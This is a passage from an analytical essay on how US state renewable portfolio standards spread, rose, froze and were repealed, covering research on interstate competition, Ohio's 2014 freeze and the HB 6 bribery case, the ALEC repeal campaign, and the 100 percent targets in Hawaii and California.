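This is the closest thing to a direct test of the competitive ratchet, and the result counts against it. When states returned to raise their targets, outside influence was weaker than influence from inside the state. If states had been trying to outdo one another, outside influence should have been strongest at that point. The finding is only about relative strength, so other states may still have affected amendments.

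The difference between adopting a law and amending it also slightly weakens Matisoff's objection. If neighbors only seemed to influence one another because they had similar wind and politics, we might expect their amendments to coincide too. The pattern is weaker for amendments, which suggests that some of the influence on adoption was real. But regional similarities may also have mattered more for a state's first law than for its later ones.

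A test like this could miss influence that reaches every state at once. If every legislature were watching California and felt more pressure each time it raised its target, all the states would feel that pressure in the same year, so comparing states with many active peers to states with few would not reveal it. The effect would look like a general upward trend, which falling costs or growing concern about climate change would also produce. The title of a 2018 article by Carley and Nicholson-Crotty, *Moving beyond theories of neighborly emulation*, points toward this wider view, and its subtitle describes the channels of energy policy information among states as "plentiful".

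Amendments also included many changes other than higher targets. Hoffer counted over 207 legislative changes to existing standards and voluntary goals between 1995 and the end of 2014. Most either made small modifications or increased the requirement, and far fewer weakened a policy significantly. The laws therefore mostly moved toward higher requirements, but not all 207 changes were increases. The total is much higher than the 33 amendments that Berry and colleagues counted through 2009, partly because it covers five more years and includes voluntary goals.

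Hoffer confirmed that income, education and ideology help explain why states adopted and amended their standards, though the effects varied with the type of decision. Other state and federal policies also helped explain these decisions. A federal policy reaches many states at once, so it could lead them to make similar amendments around the same time without responding to one another.

### Who invents provisions and who copies them

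Researchers have usually counted a policy as an innovation if it is new to the state adopting it, even when twenty other states already have it. Parinandi (2020), in *Policy Inventing and Borrowing among State Legislatures*, instead broke the standards down into hundreds of provisions and combinations of provisions. The first state to give solar power extra credit, for example, would be inventing that provision, and later adopters would be borrowing it.

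A government's ideology largely predicted whether it invented new policies, and in renewable energy the inventors tended to be liberal legislatures. In a later book, Parinandi extends the analysis to anti-abortion laws and concludes that ideological extremism largely drives invention in both areas, so the pattern isn't limited to liberals.

Borrowing was more common where legislators were at greater risk of losing their seats. Parinandi thinks this risk encourages borrowing more than it discourages invention. This makes sense if a provision that has worked elsewhere is easier to defend to voters than an untried one.

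If that is right, a liberal legislature would write a new provision because it believed in the policy, whether or not a rival state was close behind, and a more cautious legislature would go no further than what other states had already tested. The laws could then spread widely without states trying to outdo each other.

Borrowing provisions also does not necessarily make a standard stricter, because a legislature can copy an exemption as easily as a target. Parinandi, Hoose and Sohn (2024) examined provisions that states adopted between 1983 and 2011 and classed some as "pro-carbon", using both a stricter and a looser definition.

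### What predicts an ambitious target

Berry and colleagues tried to measure how much each law demanded per year, leaving hydropower out of the existing renewable share:

ambition = (target share − existing renewable share) ÷ years until the deadline

Connecticut's 2007 law required 27 percent renewable electricity when the state had 2.2 percent. That gap of 24.8 points, spread over 13 years, gives a score of 1.91 points a year. Under their 2007 laws, Oregon and New Jersey both had to add about 21 points. Oregon's target was higher, at 25 percent against 22.5, but its score was 1.17 against New Jersey's 1.63 because it had until 2025 and New Jersey had until about 2020.

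The scores for five states that acted repeatedly look a lot like a race:

| State | Ambition score, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| California | 0.47 (2002), 2.25 (2006), 2.73 (2007), 1.86 (2009) |
| Connecticut | 0.86 (2003), 1.38 (2005), 1.49 (2006), 1.91 (2007) |
| New Jersey | 0.12 (1999), 0.93 (2004), 1.50 (2006), 1.63 (2007) |
| Minnesota | 0.00 (1999), 0.38 (2001), 0.47 (2003), 0.99 (2007) |
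| Texas | 0.21 (1999), 0.32 (2005), 0.35 (2007) |

But some of this escalation is an artifact of the scoring. A state that amends its law without changing the target gets a higher score than it did a year earlier, because it has one year less to comply. California's scores for 2006 and 2007 both seem to reflect its target of 20 percent by 2010, which the legislature enacted only once, in 2006. New Jersey's last two scores are about what it would get if the same 21 points were spread over 14 years and then over 13.

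California's 2009 score is also doubtful because the governor vetoed the 33 percent bills that year. The score presumably reflects his executive orders instead. California holds three of the top five places in the full ranking of 53 entries, but two of them appear to be the same target and the third wasn't yet in a statute. The formula also doesn't account for enforcement, which was lenient for the 2010 target.

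The timing of the entries is also hard to interpret. Fifteen of the 53 date from 2007, far more than from any other year. States may have been reacting to one another, but Democrats had also made gains in state legislatures across the country in the November 2006 elections, and party control matters a great deal.

In Berry and colleagues' models of whether a state would act at all, each additional legislative chamber under Democratic control had a coefficient of 0.44 to 0.61. Under the usual interpretation, this raises the rate of adopting or amending a standard by about 55 to 84 percent. The article reports 48 to 289 percent, but its method also produces decreases of more than 100 percent, which are impossible for a rate. The evidence for this effect is moderate, since chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if party made no difference. The governor's party had no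 detectable effect. States with richer and more liberal residents were also more likely to act.

In two of the three main models, states with higher electricity prices were more likely to act. Berry and colleagues suggest that renewable power looks less expensive where electricity already costs a lot, so a standard adds less to bills and provokes less resistance. They expected that prices would eventually get high enough to turn policymakers against further increases, but saw no sign that this had happened in American states by 2008.

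The same models give only limited support to the internal ratchet. If growing local industries drove the increases everywhere, states with more renewable generation should have been more likely to raise their targets. This was true only in states where one party held more than 60 percent of legislative seats, not across all states. However, renewable output is an imperfect measure of lobbying strength, since a few large wind farms may employ fewer people than many small solar installers.

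When a state did act, party was the best predictor of how ambitious the new target was, and the only one of the 12 variables in the fuller of two models to have a clear effect. In that model, each additional Democratic chamber added 0.28 points a year to the target's ambition score. Over 11 years, roughly the average time allowed to meet a target, a legislature with two Democratic chambers would set a target about 3 points higher than one with split control.

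Carley and Miller (2012) had reached a different result with data through 2008. They found that residents' ideology and the state's economic output per person predicted stringency, but the legislature's party did not. They measured party by the Democratic share of seats in the lower chamber, while Berry and colleagues counted the chambers that Democrats controlled. Counting chambers seems better suited to the question, because a bill has to pass both chambers and a majority can usually decide what reaches a vote. But a finding that depends on this choice is not very secure, particularly with only about 50 cases.

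Neither result rules out competition. Berry and colleagues did not include other states' laws in their models, so they could not have found an effect from them. In one model, targets became more ambitious over time even after they allowed for party, income and electricity prices. States competing with California could have caused that, but so could cheaper wind turbines.

Newer papers have added few years of data. Hoffer's data end in 2014, and those in a 2024 paper by Parinandi and colleagues end in 2011. Nearly all of the evidence therefore comes from a period when a 33 percent target was high and no state law yet required 100 percent clean electricity. A state's own industry may matter more when it is larger, and rivalry may matter more once a few states are competing to be first to 100 percent, but the evidence is too old to show whether either is true.

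### What states could have been competing for

Jobs are the most obvious thing for states to compete for. Politicians talked about them, and interview and case-study research reviewed by Berry and colleagues found that the jobs argument had some influence on policymakers. But if competition for jobs had driven the laws, the states that most needed jobs should have been especially keen to adopt them, and the statistical studies found no such pattern. Richer states were more likely to act, and Lyon and Yin found that high unemployment made adoption less likely.

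Perhaps poorer states wanted the jobs too but worried more about electricity bills. A factory owner choosing between states may care more about the price of power than about the local wind industry. In California, opponents of the 33 percent law warned that it would drive employers away. So competition for investment can push a target up when a state hopes to attract turbine makers, or down when it wants to keep food-processing companies.

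States may also compete for reputation. Governor Davis could call California's standard the most ambitious in the nation in 2002, and other governors presumably wanted to say the same. States competing for reputation would focus on the headline percentage. A governor could boast that Oregon's 25 percent beat New Jersey's 22.5 percent, even though New Jersey's law required faster growth. If this motive were important, states would set targets just above their rivals' and take less care over deadlines, exemptions and penalties.

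In these years, states competed most clearly over where developers would build. Suppose a state's suppliers sell 10 million MWh a year, and the legislature raises the target by 10 percentage points. The suppliers now need certificates for another 1 million MWh. If they can buy from anywhere in the region, and in-state plants supply a fifth of the certificates, the increase supports 200,000 MWh of new local generation. If the legislature reserves the whole increase for local plants, it supports all 1 million MWh. To get the same local generation with an open market, the state would have to raise its target by 50 points.

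A legislature that wants local jobs can refuse to count power from neighboring states toward its target, which is easier than setting a higher target than theirs. Many states did this to some extent, for example by accepting only local plants for their solar carve-outs. These preferences are good evidence that states were competing to attract plants rather than to set higher targets.

This kind of competition also causes conflict. *Competition and Collaboration in Renewable Portfolio Standard Policy Design* (2018), a Tufts University paper on New England, warned that incompatible state rules could slow renewable development and might violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can discriminate against trade with one another. The paper took lawsuits against the standards in Massachusetts and Colorado as a sign that this conflict had already begun.

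In-state preferences could still help raise a target because they concentrate the benefits among local companies and workers, who then have a reason to support the bill. Senator Sharon Runner would have had less reason to vote for California's 33 percent law if most of the plants had been going to Nevada. But these preferences can also make a standard more expensive and divide its supporters, as the dispute over imports did in California in 2009.

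## 2012 to 2021: the first freezes and repeals

Ohio became the first state to freeze its renewable targets in 2014, according to PV Tech's *New Ohio bill extends freeze on clean energy mandates*, and it cut them in 2019. Kansas made its standard voluntary in 2015. West Virginia repealed its standard the same year, and Montana repealed its own in 2021. Before 2014, legislatures had amended their standards many times but had rarely weakened them much.

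### Ohio's 2008 standard

Ohio got 85 percent of its electricity from coal when its Democratic governor, Ted Strickland, persuaded the legislature to adopt a standard with only one vote against it. WOSU's *25% generation by 2025* (2025), a history by a Columbus public radio station, reports that he announced the proposal flanked by the heads of the state manufacturers' association and the AFL-CIO, the union federation. The most prominent opponent was FirstEnergy, a utility whose power plants ran mostly on coal and nuclear fuel.

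Ohio's law required only half as much renewable electricity as WOSU's description of the goal, 25 percent by 2025. Connor explains in the official summary, *Am. Sub. S.B. 221*, that 25 percent had to come from "alternative" energy, and up to half of this could come from "advanced" sources such as clean coal technology and new nuclear plants. The renewable requirement rose from 0.25 percent in 2009 to 2.5 percent in 2014 and 12.5 percent in 2024. At least half of the renewable power had to come from plants in Ohio. A supplier could stop adding renewable power once it expected compliance to raise its supply costs by 3 percent.

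The law seemed to be working at first. Ohio ranked second in the country in solar manufacturing in 2010, and in 2011 utilities were meeting or exceeding their targets. But Strickland lost the 2010 election to John Kasich, a Republican, and new drilling methods soon made it profitable to extract natural gas from the shale under eastern Ohio.

### The campaign for repeal

According to Fischer, a critic of both groups, the Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, brought a model bill to repeal state renewable standards to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) in May 2012. ALEC is an association of state legislators that drafts bills for its members to introduce at home. Its board adopted the bill that October as the Electricity Freedom Act. The Washington Post's *Climate skeptic group works to reverse renewable energy mandates* reports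 that the bill described such standards as "essentially a tax on consumers of electricity." In *ALEC to States*, Wynn (2012), ALEC's energy director, argued that 29 states faced higher electricity rates and slower growth unless they repealed their standards outright.

Legislators had proposed repeal before ALEC did. Testimony to the Kansas Legislature (2013) listed earlier repeal bills in five states, beginning with Minnesota in 2010. ALEC then gave its members a model bill and made repeal a priority for 2013. Legislators in six states introduced the model bill that year, according to the Center for Media and Democracy (2013), which campaigns against ALEC.

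The Center for the New Energy Economy's *State Renewable Portfolio Standards Hold Steady or Expand in 2013 Session* (2013) counted 121 bills on renewable standards by mid-June. Of these, 29 would have strengthened a standard and 26 would have rolled one back, and none of the 26 had become law. Only ten of the 26 proposed to repeal a standard, lower its targets or postpone its deadlines. Most of the others would have let suppliers count large dams or non-renewable fuels toward the standard.

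One of the most closely watched bills, in North Carolina, began as a full repeal of the state's requirement of 12.5 percent by 2021. Its sponsors later amended it to freeze the requirement at 6 percent. Republicans dominated the legislature, so the bill looked likely to pass. But Jim Rogers, the chief executive of Duke Energy, the country's largest electric utility, publicly opposed it. He said Duke would support the standard as long as it kept its cap on the costs utilities could pass on to customers. The bill died in committee, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Renewable Energy Incentives Survive Lobby Attack* (2013), and DSIRE still listed the 12.5 percent requirement in 2026.

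Other utilities took positions similar to Duke's. Pew Charitable Trusts found that utilities rarely pushed for repeal, even when they had initially opposed a standard, because they had since committed resources to complying with it. An analyst at the Heartland Institute called this one of his group's biggest obstacles.

In Kansas, where the standard required 20 percent by 2020, the local wind industry did more to stop the bill. Wind supplied 11.4 percent of the state's electricity in 2012, and its trade association estimated that the industry supported 2,000 to 3,000 jobs. Scott Schwab, a Republican representative, disliked energy mandates and doubted that people were causing climate change. He voted to block the rollback anyway because of the jobs. He also resented that most of the arguments for it came from national groups rather than Kansans.

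Canary Media (2013) reported that ALEC had then drafted two gentler model bills for 2014, which would replace mandates with voluntary programs and broaden the list of eligible sources.

### Ohio's freeze and the 2019 cut

A bill to repeal Ohio's standard stalled in 2013. The next year the legislature passed a milder bill, SB 310, whose 18 sponsors were all Republicans, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill Number 310* (2014). It froze the renewable requirement at 2.5 percent for 2015 and 2016 and delayed every later step by two years. It also dropped the advanced energy half of the 2008 target. McClelland's official summary, *Sub. S.B. 310*, says officials had interpreted this half as unenforceable until 2025 because it had no yearly targets. Dropping it greatly reduced the headline percentage without changing what suppliers had to do in 2014.

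| Law | 2014 | 2016 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 221 (2008) | 2.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| SB 310 (2014) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| HB 6 (2019) | already past | already past | 8.5% | no requirement |

*Renewable share required of Ohio suppliers, excluding advanced energy.*

The freeze delayed the 12.5 percent requirement but did not lower it. A supplier with constant sales of 10 million MWh a year would have needed 10.5 million certificates from 2015 to 2026 under the 2008 law, and 8.5 million after the freeze. The change was greater for developers in Ohio because SB 310 also ended the in-state rule, which would have required at least 5.25 million of the original 10.5 million certificates to come from Ohio plants.

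In 2014 the legislature also tripled the required distance between a wind turbine and the nearest property line, adding the change to a budget bill after committee hearings had ended. Mark Shanahan, who had led a state energy agency under Strickland, told WOSU that developers then abandoned $5 billion to $7 billion of planned wind farms. Shanahan helped create the 2008 law and is not a neutral source, but a professor at Ohio State University also told WOSU that the growth of wind power flattened after the change.

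Kasich's office defended the freeze as a chance to review the standards. Earthjustice's *Coming Clean in Ohio* quotes the office as saying it was naive to think government could create such a system perfectly the first time. But the legislature had largely decided the outcome of the review in advance. SB 310 set up a committee to study the mandates' costs and benefits, and also stated the legislature's intent to reduce the mandates.

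Earthjustice, an environmental law group, credits ALEC with a key role in the freeze, but it is hard to know how much difference ALEC made. Strickland said that FirstEnergy began pressing legislators to reverse the standard almost as soon as Kasich took office, before the model bill existed. Gas companies were also becoming richer and more influential. Kasich vetoed one of the later attempts to weaken the standard, and the targets began rising again in 2017.

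His successor, Mike DeWine, signed HB 6 in July 2019. The law cut the 2026 requirement from 12.5 to 8.5 percent and ended the standard after that year (O'Donnell, Pirik and Vorys 2019, *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation*). It also lowered the effective requirement below 8.5 percent by leaving the largest industrial customers' electricity out of the calculation and subtracting the output of certain new solar farms from suppliers' obligations.

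The same law required customers to pay $150 million a year to keep two nuclear plants open and $20 million a year to solar projects. It also made them cover the losses of two old coal plants, one of them in Indiana. A household could pay up to $2.35 a month in these new charges, so it is hard to see the cut in the renewable standard as an effort to protect customers from the cost of energy subsidies.

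FirstEnergy had bribed Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, to pass HB 6. Householder received a 20-year federal prison sentence for his part in the $60 million scheme. FirstEnergy paid a fine and dismissed executives under a deferred prosecution agreement. An act that took effect in August 2025 repealed parts of HB 6, including the section on the coal charge (Ohio Senate, 2025), but DSIRE still listed the renewable requirement as 8.5 percent by 2026.

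HB 6 is poor evidence of how renewable standards fare in ordinary politics because nobody knows whether it would have passed without the bribery. SB 310 is better evidence because the bribery case concerned HB 6, which came later.

### Kansas, West Virginia and Montana

Kansas turned its 20 percent requirement into a voluntary goal in 2015, two years after legislators had blocked a rollback. Republicans controlled the state both times, and the wind industry had not collapsed in between. Perhaps the industry had less reason to defend the mandate. Barbose's survey, *U.S. State Renewables Portfolio & Clean Electricity Standards* (2024), found that renewable power in the Midwest had grown far faster than the standards required, because wind and solar were attractive investments there anyway. If Kansas developers could sell their power without the mandate, they would lose little from its repeal.

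West Virginia's standard never had much to do with renewables, because it let suppliers use non-renewable sources, including some that burned coal. *Pro-Carbon Policymaking in Renewable Portfolio Standards* (Parinandi, Hoose and Sohn, 2024) finds that states with high coal production tended to adopt fossil-friendly provisions to protect the industry from possible federal rules under President Obama. A repeal bill died in committee in 2013. The legislature repealed the standard in early 2015, shortly after Republicans won control for the first time in more than 80 years.

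Montana legislators proposed repealing the state's standard in 2011, arguing that it distorted the free market. Two years later the legislature made only small changes, such as counting expansions of existing dams. The state repealed the standard in 2021, when it had its first Republican governor in 16 years. By then the standard had been at its final level of 15 percent since 2015 and was no longer pushing suppliers to add more renewable power.

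### Stokes's account of how opponents organize

An internal ratchet depends on policy feedback, in which a law creates its own defenders. Leah Stokes, a political scientist, argues that this feedback can also work in reverse. She concluded in her 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Power politics*, that the balance of power between supportive and opposing interest groups explained reversals better than party control, public opinion or officials' learning. Her 2020 book, *Short Circuiting Policy*, develops the argument through case studies of Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. She drew on 108 interviews and thousands of pages of regulatory proceedings, according to *Energy Policy* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

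Stokes's argument starts with the "fog of enactment", her term for the gap between what people expect from a law when it passes and what it does. Energy laws are technical, and legislators and their staff admitted to her that they often couldn't predict the consequences. In the Niskanen Center interview *When and Where Can Climate Policy Succeed*, she says Congress often concentrates on provisions that turn out not to matter much and neglects others that do. Companies that stand to lose from a law may therefore not fight it very hard. Once it takes effect, they learn what it costs them, and so do similar companies in other states. They then lobby to weaken it, and each success leaves the law's supporters with less money and fewer workers to resist the next attempt.

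Ohio is good evidence for the last step. Stokes writes that by 2019, after a decade of attacks, the state had few clean energy jobs or advocates left to oppose HB 6. Several unions lobbied for the bill because they wanted to save jobs at the nuclear and coal plants. Twelve hours after the bill passed, the bankrupt FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the plants went back on its commitment to keep the unions' contracts.

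The fog explains less about FirstEnergy. The company had opposed the standard in 2008 and lost, so it evidently didn't need to see the law in operation to know it was a threat. It also can't have learned much from a requirement that had reached only 2.5 percent by 2014. The unexpected change was the arrival of cheap shale gas, which hurt coal and nuclear plants far more than the small amount of wind and solar did. The fog probably explains more about the legislators, since almost all the Republicans among them had voted for the 2008 law. Stokes argues that utilities and industries dependent on fossil fuels then spent years eroding Republican support.

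Kansas also fits the argument poorly. Stokes's dissertation presents it as a state that had resisted attempts at reversal, but its standard became voluntary in the year she finished. Her book emphasizes the opponents who came from outside the state through conservative networks. That may be right, but those networks had also been active in 2013, when they lost. An explanation based on the balance of power needs a way to measure that balance before the vote. Otherwise we can always conclude that the winning side was stronger. West Virginia and Montana fit even less well, because neither standard was imposing a growing burden that opponents had only recently discovered.

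Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, a generally favorable review, objects that utilities do not all take the same side. Some have adopted clean energy goals stricter than their states require, and some support clean electricity standards because they own nuclear plants that would benefit. Joshua Basseches, who studies environmental policy, makes a similar point in his book *Owning the Green Grid*. In Inside Climate News' *How Utility Companies and States Shaped America's Clean Energy Transition*, he said that utilities helped enact renewable standards in some states but behaved more like fossil fuel companies where they owned expensive power plants.

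### What separated the states that held

Party control is the obvious alternative to Stokes's explanation, and it fits the timing in West Virginia and Montana better. Republicans held the legislature in every reversal, but they also held it in North Carolina and Kansas in 2013, when the rollbacks failed. Republican control seems to have made reversal possible but not to have been enough to cause it.

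Cost doesn't explain well which states weakened their standards and which kept them. Regulators in Kansas estimated that the standard had added less than 2 percent to electricity bills. Dennis Hedke, a leading opponent, thought the figure was closer to 10 percent including grid upgrades, but he offered that estimate in 2013, when his campaign against the standard failed. Ohio and North Carolina both limited what their standards could cost. Some northeastern states with expensive solar carve-outs have kept their standards even though Barbose puts their compliance costs at 11 to 12 percent of bills.

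A large local renewable industry did not guarantee that a standard would survive intact, either. Ohio had solar factories and Kansas had wind farms, but an Ohio factory can sell panels to other states, and a Kansas wind farm may not need a mandate to find a buyer. Companies have the most reason to defend a standard when they would lose their customers without it, which may be why the end of Ohio's in-state rule mattered so much.

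The position of the main utility best explains the difference between Ohio and North Carolina. FirstEnergy's coal and nuclear plants had to compete with cheap gas and renewables, so weakening the standard helped protect them. Duke's utilities in North Carolina were regulated monopolies that could recover compliance costs from customers, up to the cap. As long as that continued, Duke had little to gain from repeal. The utilities' general attitudes to renewables explain less of the difference, since Duke's Ohio subsidiary was one of the owners of the coal plants that HB 6 subsidized.

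## 2015 to 2024: from half to all of a state's electricity

In 2015, the year Kansas made its standard voluntary, Hawaii became the first state to require its utilities to get all of their power from renewable sources. By May 2026, DSIRE's map showed 23 states and the District of Columbia with a 100 percent target. Six of those states had only a clean energy goal, and most of the others also counted sources other than renewables toward the target.

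### Hawaii's utility was ahead of the law

Hawaii relied on imported fuel for more than 80 percent of its electricity. *Governor Ige signs bill setting 100 percent renewable energy goal* (Office of the Governor of Hawaii, 2015) put the state's spending on foreign oil for all uses at roughly $5 billion a year. *Act 97* (Hawaii Legislature, 2015) opens with a complaint about this expense, and its findings mention no other state.

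Chris Lee, a Democratic representative in Hawaii, proposed requiring 70 percent renewable electricity by 2035 and 100 percent by 2040. His bill would also have bound hotels and other large customers that generated their own power. The Hawaii House Committee on Energy & Environmental Protection's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 217* (2015) lists the hotel company Starwood among the few opponents, and the House soon dropped that part. The committee moved the final deadline to 2045. The Senate preferred 2050, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on 2045, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Lawmakers set goal of 100% renewable energy by 2045*. The bill then passed 50 to 1 in the House and 24 to 1 in the Senate (Mykleseth, *Legislature OKs bill setting goal for green energy*, 2015). Six House Republicans voted for it.

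The near-term targets make it less surprising that Hawaiian Electric and its sister companies supported the bill. The companies had already filed a plan to reach 65 percent by 2030, according to the state's consumer advocate in *House Bill No. 623* (Ono, 2015), and the bill kept the existing requirement of 40 percent by that year. The head of the state's economic development department unsuccessfully asked legislators to raise the 2030 target to 60 percent in *HB 623, HD2* (Salaveria, 2015). Legislators did raise the 2020 target from 25 to 30 percent, but the utility was already near 23 percent in 2015, according to the department's later testimony, *HB 623, HD2, SD1* (DBEDT, 2015).

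The law requires the renewable share to rise by 1 percentage point a year in the 2020s, 3 points in the 2030s and 6 points from 2040 to 2045, so most of the increase comes after 2030. Mike Gabbard, who chaired the Senate's energy committee, said he would be 97 at the deadline.

After 2030, the law also lets regulators excuse a utility that cannot get enough renewable power in a way that benefits Hawaii's economy compared with fossil fuels. The Ulupono Initiative, an investment company that supported the bill, expected the last 10 to 20 percent to be very expensive with existing technology and regarded the waiver as the answer.

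The percentage also overstated the renewable share of electricity. Henry Curtis of Life of the Land, an environmental group, told the Senate committee that the state's formula added customers' rooftop solar power to the renewable total but left it out of total sales. Suppose a utility sells 50 MWh from wind farms and 50 MWh from diesel plants, while its customers' panels generate another 50 MWh. The formula divides 100 MWh of renewable power by 100 MWh of sales and gives 100 percent, although a third of the electricity comes from diesel. Curtis asked for a correction, but the act did not change the formula.

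The electrical workers' union, IBEW Local 1260, also supported the bill and thought 100 percent was achievable. It asked for language to protect utility workers' jobs, but the final act contains none.

### SB 350 and the failure of 2017

Kevin de León, the Democratic leader of California's Senate, wrote the bills for the state's next two increases. The first, SB 350 in 2015, raised the target from 33 percent by 2020 to 50 percent by 2030. It also required suppliers to get 65 percent of their renewable power through contracts of at least ten years, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. Long contracts should make it easier for developers to borrow money for new plants.

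When the legislature raised the target in 2006 and 2011, the three big utilities had not yet met the previous one. But in 2016 they together got 34.76 percent of their sales from renewables, according to Power Magazine, already more than the 33 percent required for 2020. De León expected the state to reach 50 percent in the early 2020s "without breaking a sweat", according to CalWatchdog's *How California Senate leader’s 100% renewable energy bill lost its way* (2017).

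In January 2017 de León introduced SB 100, which would require 60 percent by 2030 and set a 100 percent target for 2045. The Senate passed it 25 to 13, and the Assembly's energy committee approved it 10 to 4 in July. In September, he amended the bill on the Assembly floor to change how it treated the State Water Project, the system of pumps and canals that moves water around California. The Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 100 (De León)* (2018) explains that, under the Assembly's rules, the amendments sent the bill back to the energy committee. The session ended before the committee voted again.

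The three utilities had argued in a joint letter that the bill failed to protect customers from price rises (climatechange.ie's *California bid for 100% clean energy stalls*). But business groups had been making similar arguments for months, and the bill had still passed the same committee. The new opponent in September was IBEW Local 1245, which represents electrical workers in northern California. One of its representatives, Hunter Stern, says in *Senate Bill 100 Deferred or Deterred?* that a grid cannot physically run on wind and solar power alone. He also worried that customers would attach more equipment to the grid without state oversight, putting his members at risk. CalWatchdog relays a report that the union thought de León had broken a promise to protect jobs.

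Advocates of the bill were surprised. Michelle Kinman of Environment California said that IBEW locals had appeared at events for the bill as late as a week before the session ended. Stern denied that the union had ever supported it, though Kinman may have been talking about other locals.

The bill was also tied up in a larger negotiation. Governor Jerry Brown wanted to integrate California's grid with those of neighboring states, and legislators could not agree on a package that included both measures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly advances 100% clean energy bill* (2018). In *California's 100% Clean Energy Bill Faces Setback*, Wisland (2017) was encouraged that the late arguments were about how to reach a zero-carbon grid rather than whether to have one. She had worked on the bill for the Union of Concerned Scientists, so her reading was hopeful, and the next year's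 debate only partly supports it.

### A narrow vote in 2018

In July 2018 PG&E, Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric still opposed SB 100, along with the state's main business, farming and oil industry groups. The committee listed no IBEW local as a supporter or an opponent. Sacramento's municipal utility supported SB 100, as did two organizations that usually worry about electricity bills, The Utility Reform Network and the state's own Office of Ratepayer Advocates. Other supporters included the wind and solar trade groups, Tesla, and companies with no obvious stake in electricity policy, such as Ben & Jerry's.

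De León had made several concessions by then. The steps toward 60 percent had become smaller. State agencies had to prevent "unreasonable impacts" on customers' bills. City-owned utilities could buy less renewable power than other utilities if they got more than 40 percent of their power from large dams; the threshold had been 50 percent.

These changes were barely enough. On August 28, thirteen Assembly Democrats held back their votes, and the bill fell four votes short on the first tally. De León came to the floor and talked at length with Ken Cooley, one of the holdouts, who then voted yes. The bill passed 44 to 33, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 25 to 13 (Dawid, *California May Join Hawaii With 100 Percent Renewable Energy by 2045*, 2018). Nine Assembly Democrats voted no, according to CalWatchdog's *9 Assembly Democrats opposed 100% renewable energy bill* (2018).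 Catharine Baker, from the San Francisco suburbs, was the only Republican to vote yes.

The Assembly had passed the 2002, 2006 and 2011 laws with 55, 51 and 55 votes. If each increase creates more beneficiaries, we might expect each new bill to pass more easily, but this one did not. Part of the reason may have been personal, since the bill's author, de León, was challenging Dianne Feinstein for her US Senate seat, and several legislators, including the Assembly's speaker, had endorsed her. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who presented the bill, told her colleagues that they didn't have to like its author.

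Some legislators objected to the bill's cost. Adam Gray, a Democrat from the farming city of Merced, called it discriminatory because his poor constituents would pay higher rates. Courthouse News reported that his district had a large hydroelectric plant, which did not count toward the renewable target. Rocky Chavez, a Republican who had helped Brown renew the state's carbon market a year earlier, said he had offered to coauthor the bill if it included the same kind of cost safeguards, but never got an answer.

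### What 100 percent counts, and whom it binds

Different sources qualify for California's 60 percent and 100 percent targets. The 60 percent renewable target excludes nuclear power and large dams, but both can count toward the remaining 40 percent, and regulators could also admit gas plants that capture their emissions, according to Fuels & Lubes' *California lawmakers pass historic bill mandating carbon free energy*. Wisland put California's 2016 supply at about 25 percent eligible renewables and another 19 percent nuclear and large hydropower. About 44 percent of the state's supply could therefore count toward the 100 percent target before anyone had built anything in response to the law.

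The two figures also have different legal force. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 100* (2018), a retail seller must get 60 percent of its power from renewables by the end of 2030, and it faces penalties if it falls short without a waiver. The 100 percent figure is in another section, which begins "It is the policy of the state". That section requires state agencies to include the goal in their planning and report on progress every four years. It also bars them from changing the rules for enforcing the renewable standard against sellers.

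Press reports often missed this. *California governor commits to 100 percent clean energy* (Groom, 2018) described a bill "requiring" the state to use only carbon-free power by 2045. But SB 100 by itself provides no penalty for a seller that gets 60 percent of its power from renewables in 2046 and the rest from ordinary gas plants. Regulators could still make that difficult, because they can use their existing powers to pursue the goal, and the statute lets the commission require more renewable power than the listed percentages.

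SB 1020, passed in 2022, added interim targets of 90 percent by 2035 and 95 percent by 2040 toward the zero-carbon goal. The renewable requirement stayed at 60 percent. Meeting the zero-carbon goal would not necessarily eliminate fossil fuels from California's grid. Clean Air Task Force's *Renewable Portfolio Standard and Clean Energy Standard* notes that clean power sold to other states counts toward California's total, so the state could still generate some of its own power from fossil fuels.

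### How fast the targets rise

A higher final target does not always mean a faster increase. Berry and colleagues' ambition score used the renewable power a state already had as its baseline. The table below instead uses an earlier legal target and divides the increase by the number of years allowed.

| Law | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB X1-2 (2011) | 20% in 2013 | 33% in 2020 | 1.9 |
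| California, SB 350 (2015) | 33% in 2020 | 50% in 2030 | 1.7 |
| California, SB 100 (2018), renewable requirement | 33% in 2020 | 60% in 2030 | 2.7 |
| California, SB 100 (2018), zero-carbon goal | 60% in 2030 | 100% in 2045 | 2.7 |
| California, SB 1020 (2022), first step | 60% in 2030 | 90% in 2035 | 6.0 |
| California, SB 1020 (2022), later steps | 90% in 2035 | 100% in 2045 | 1.0 |

SB 350 raised California's headline target by more than any earlier state law, but it set a slightly slower pace than the 2011 law. SB 100 then accelerated the pace. For a seller with 10 million MWh of annual sales, it raised SB 350's 2030 requirement by 1 million MWh.

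The table still overstates the effort, because it starts from the legal minimum for 2020, which the big utilities had already exceeded in 2016. They were at 34.76 percent that year, so they needed to add 1.1 percentage points a year to reach 50 percent by 2030, or 1.8 to reach 60 percent.

The jump to 6 points a year under SB 1020 is mostly a result of counting nuclear power and large dams toward the target. If these still supplied 19 percent of electricity in 2030, a state with 60 percent renewables would already be at 79 percent. It would then need 11 more points by 2035, or 2.2 a year. The annual increase would have to be larger if the nuclear plants had closed by then.

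### The states that followed

When Brown signed SB 100 in September 2018, Hawaii was the only other state with a similar goal. At least six more states passed laws with 100 percent targets or goals the next year, and others followed. The table shows eight of the laws, but not those Nevada, Maine and Colorado passed in 2019.

| State | Year | Final target | Deadline | Party control | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
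| Hawaii | 2015 | 100% renewable | 2045 | Democratic | Utility obligation, with waivers |
| California | 2018 | 100% zero-carbon | 2045 | Democratic | State policy |
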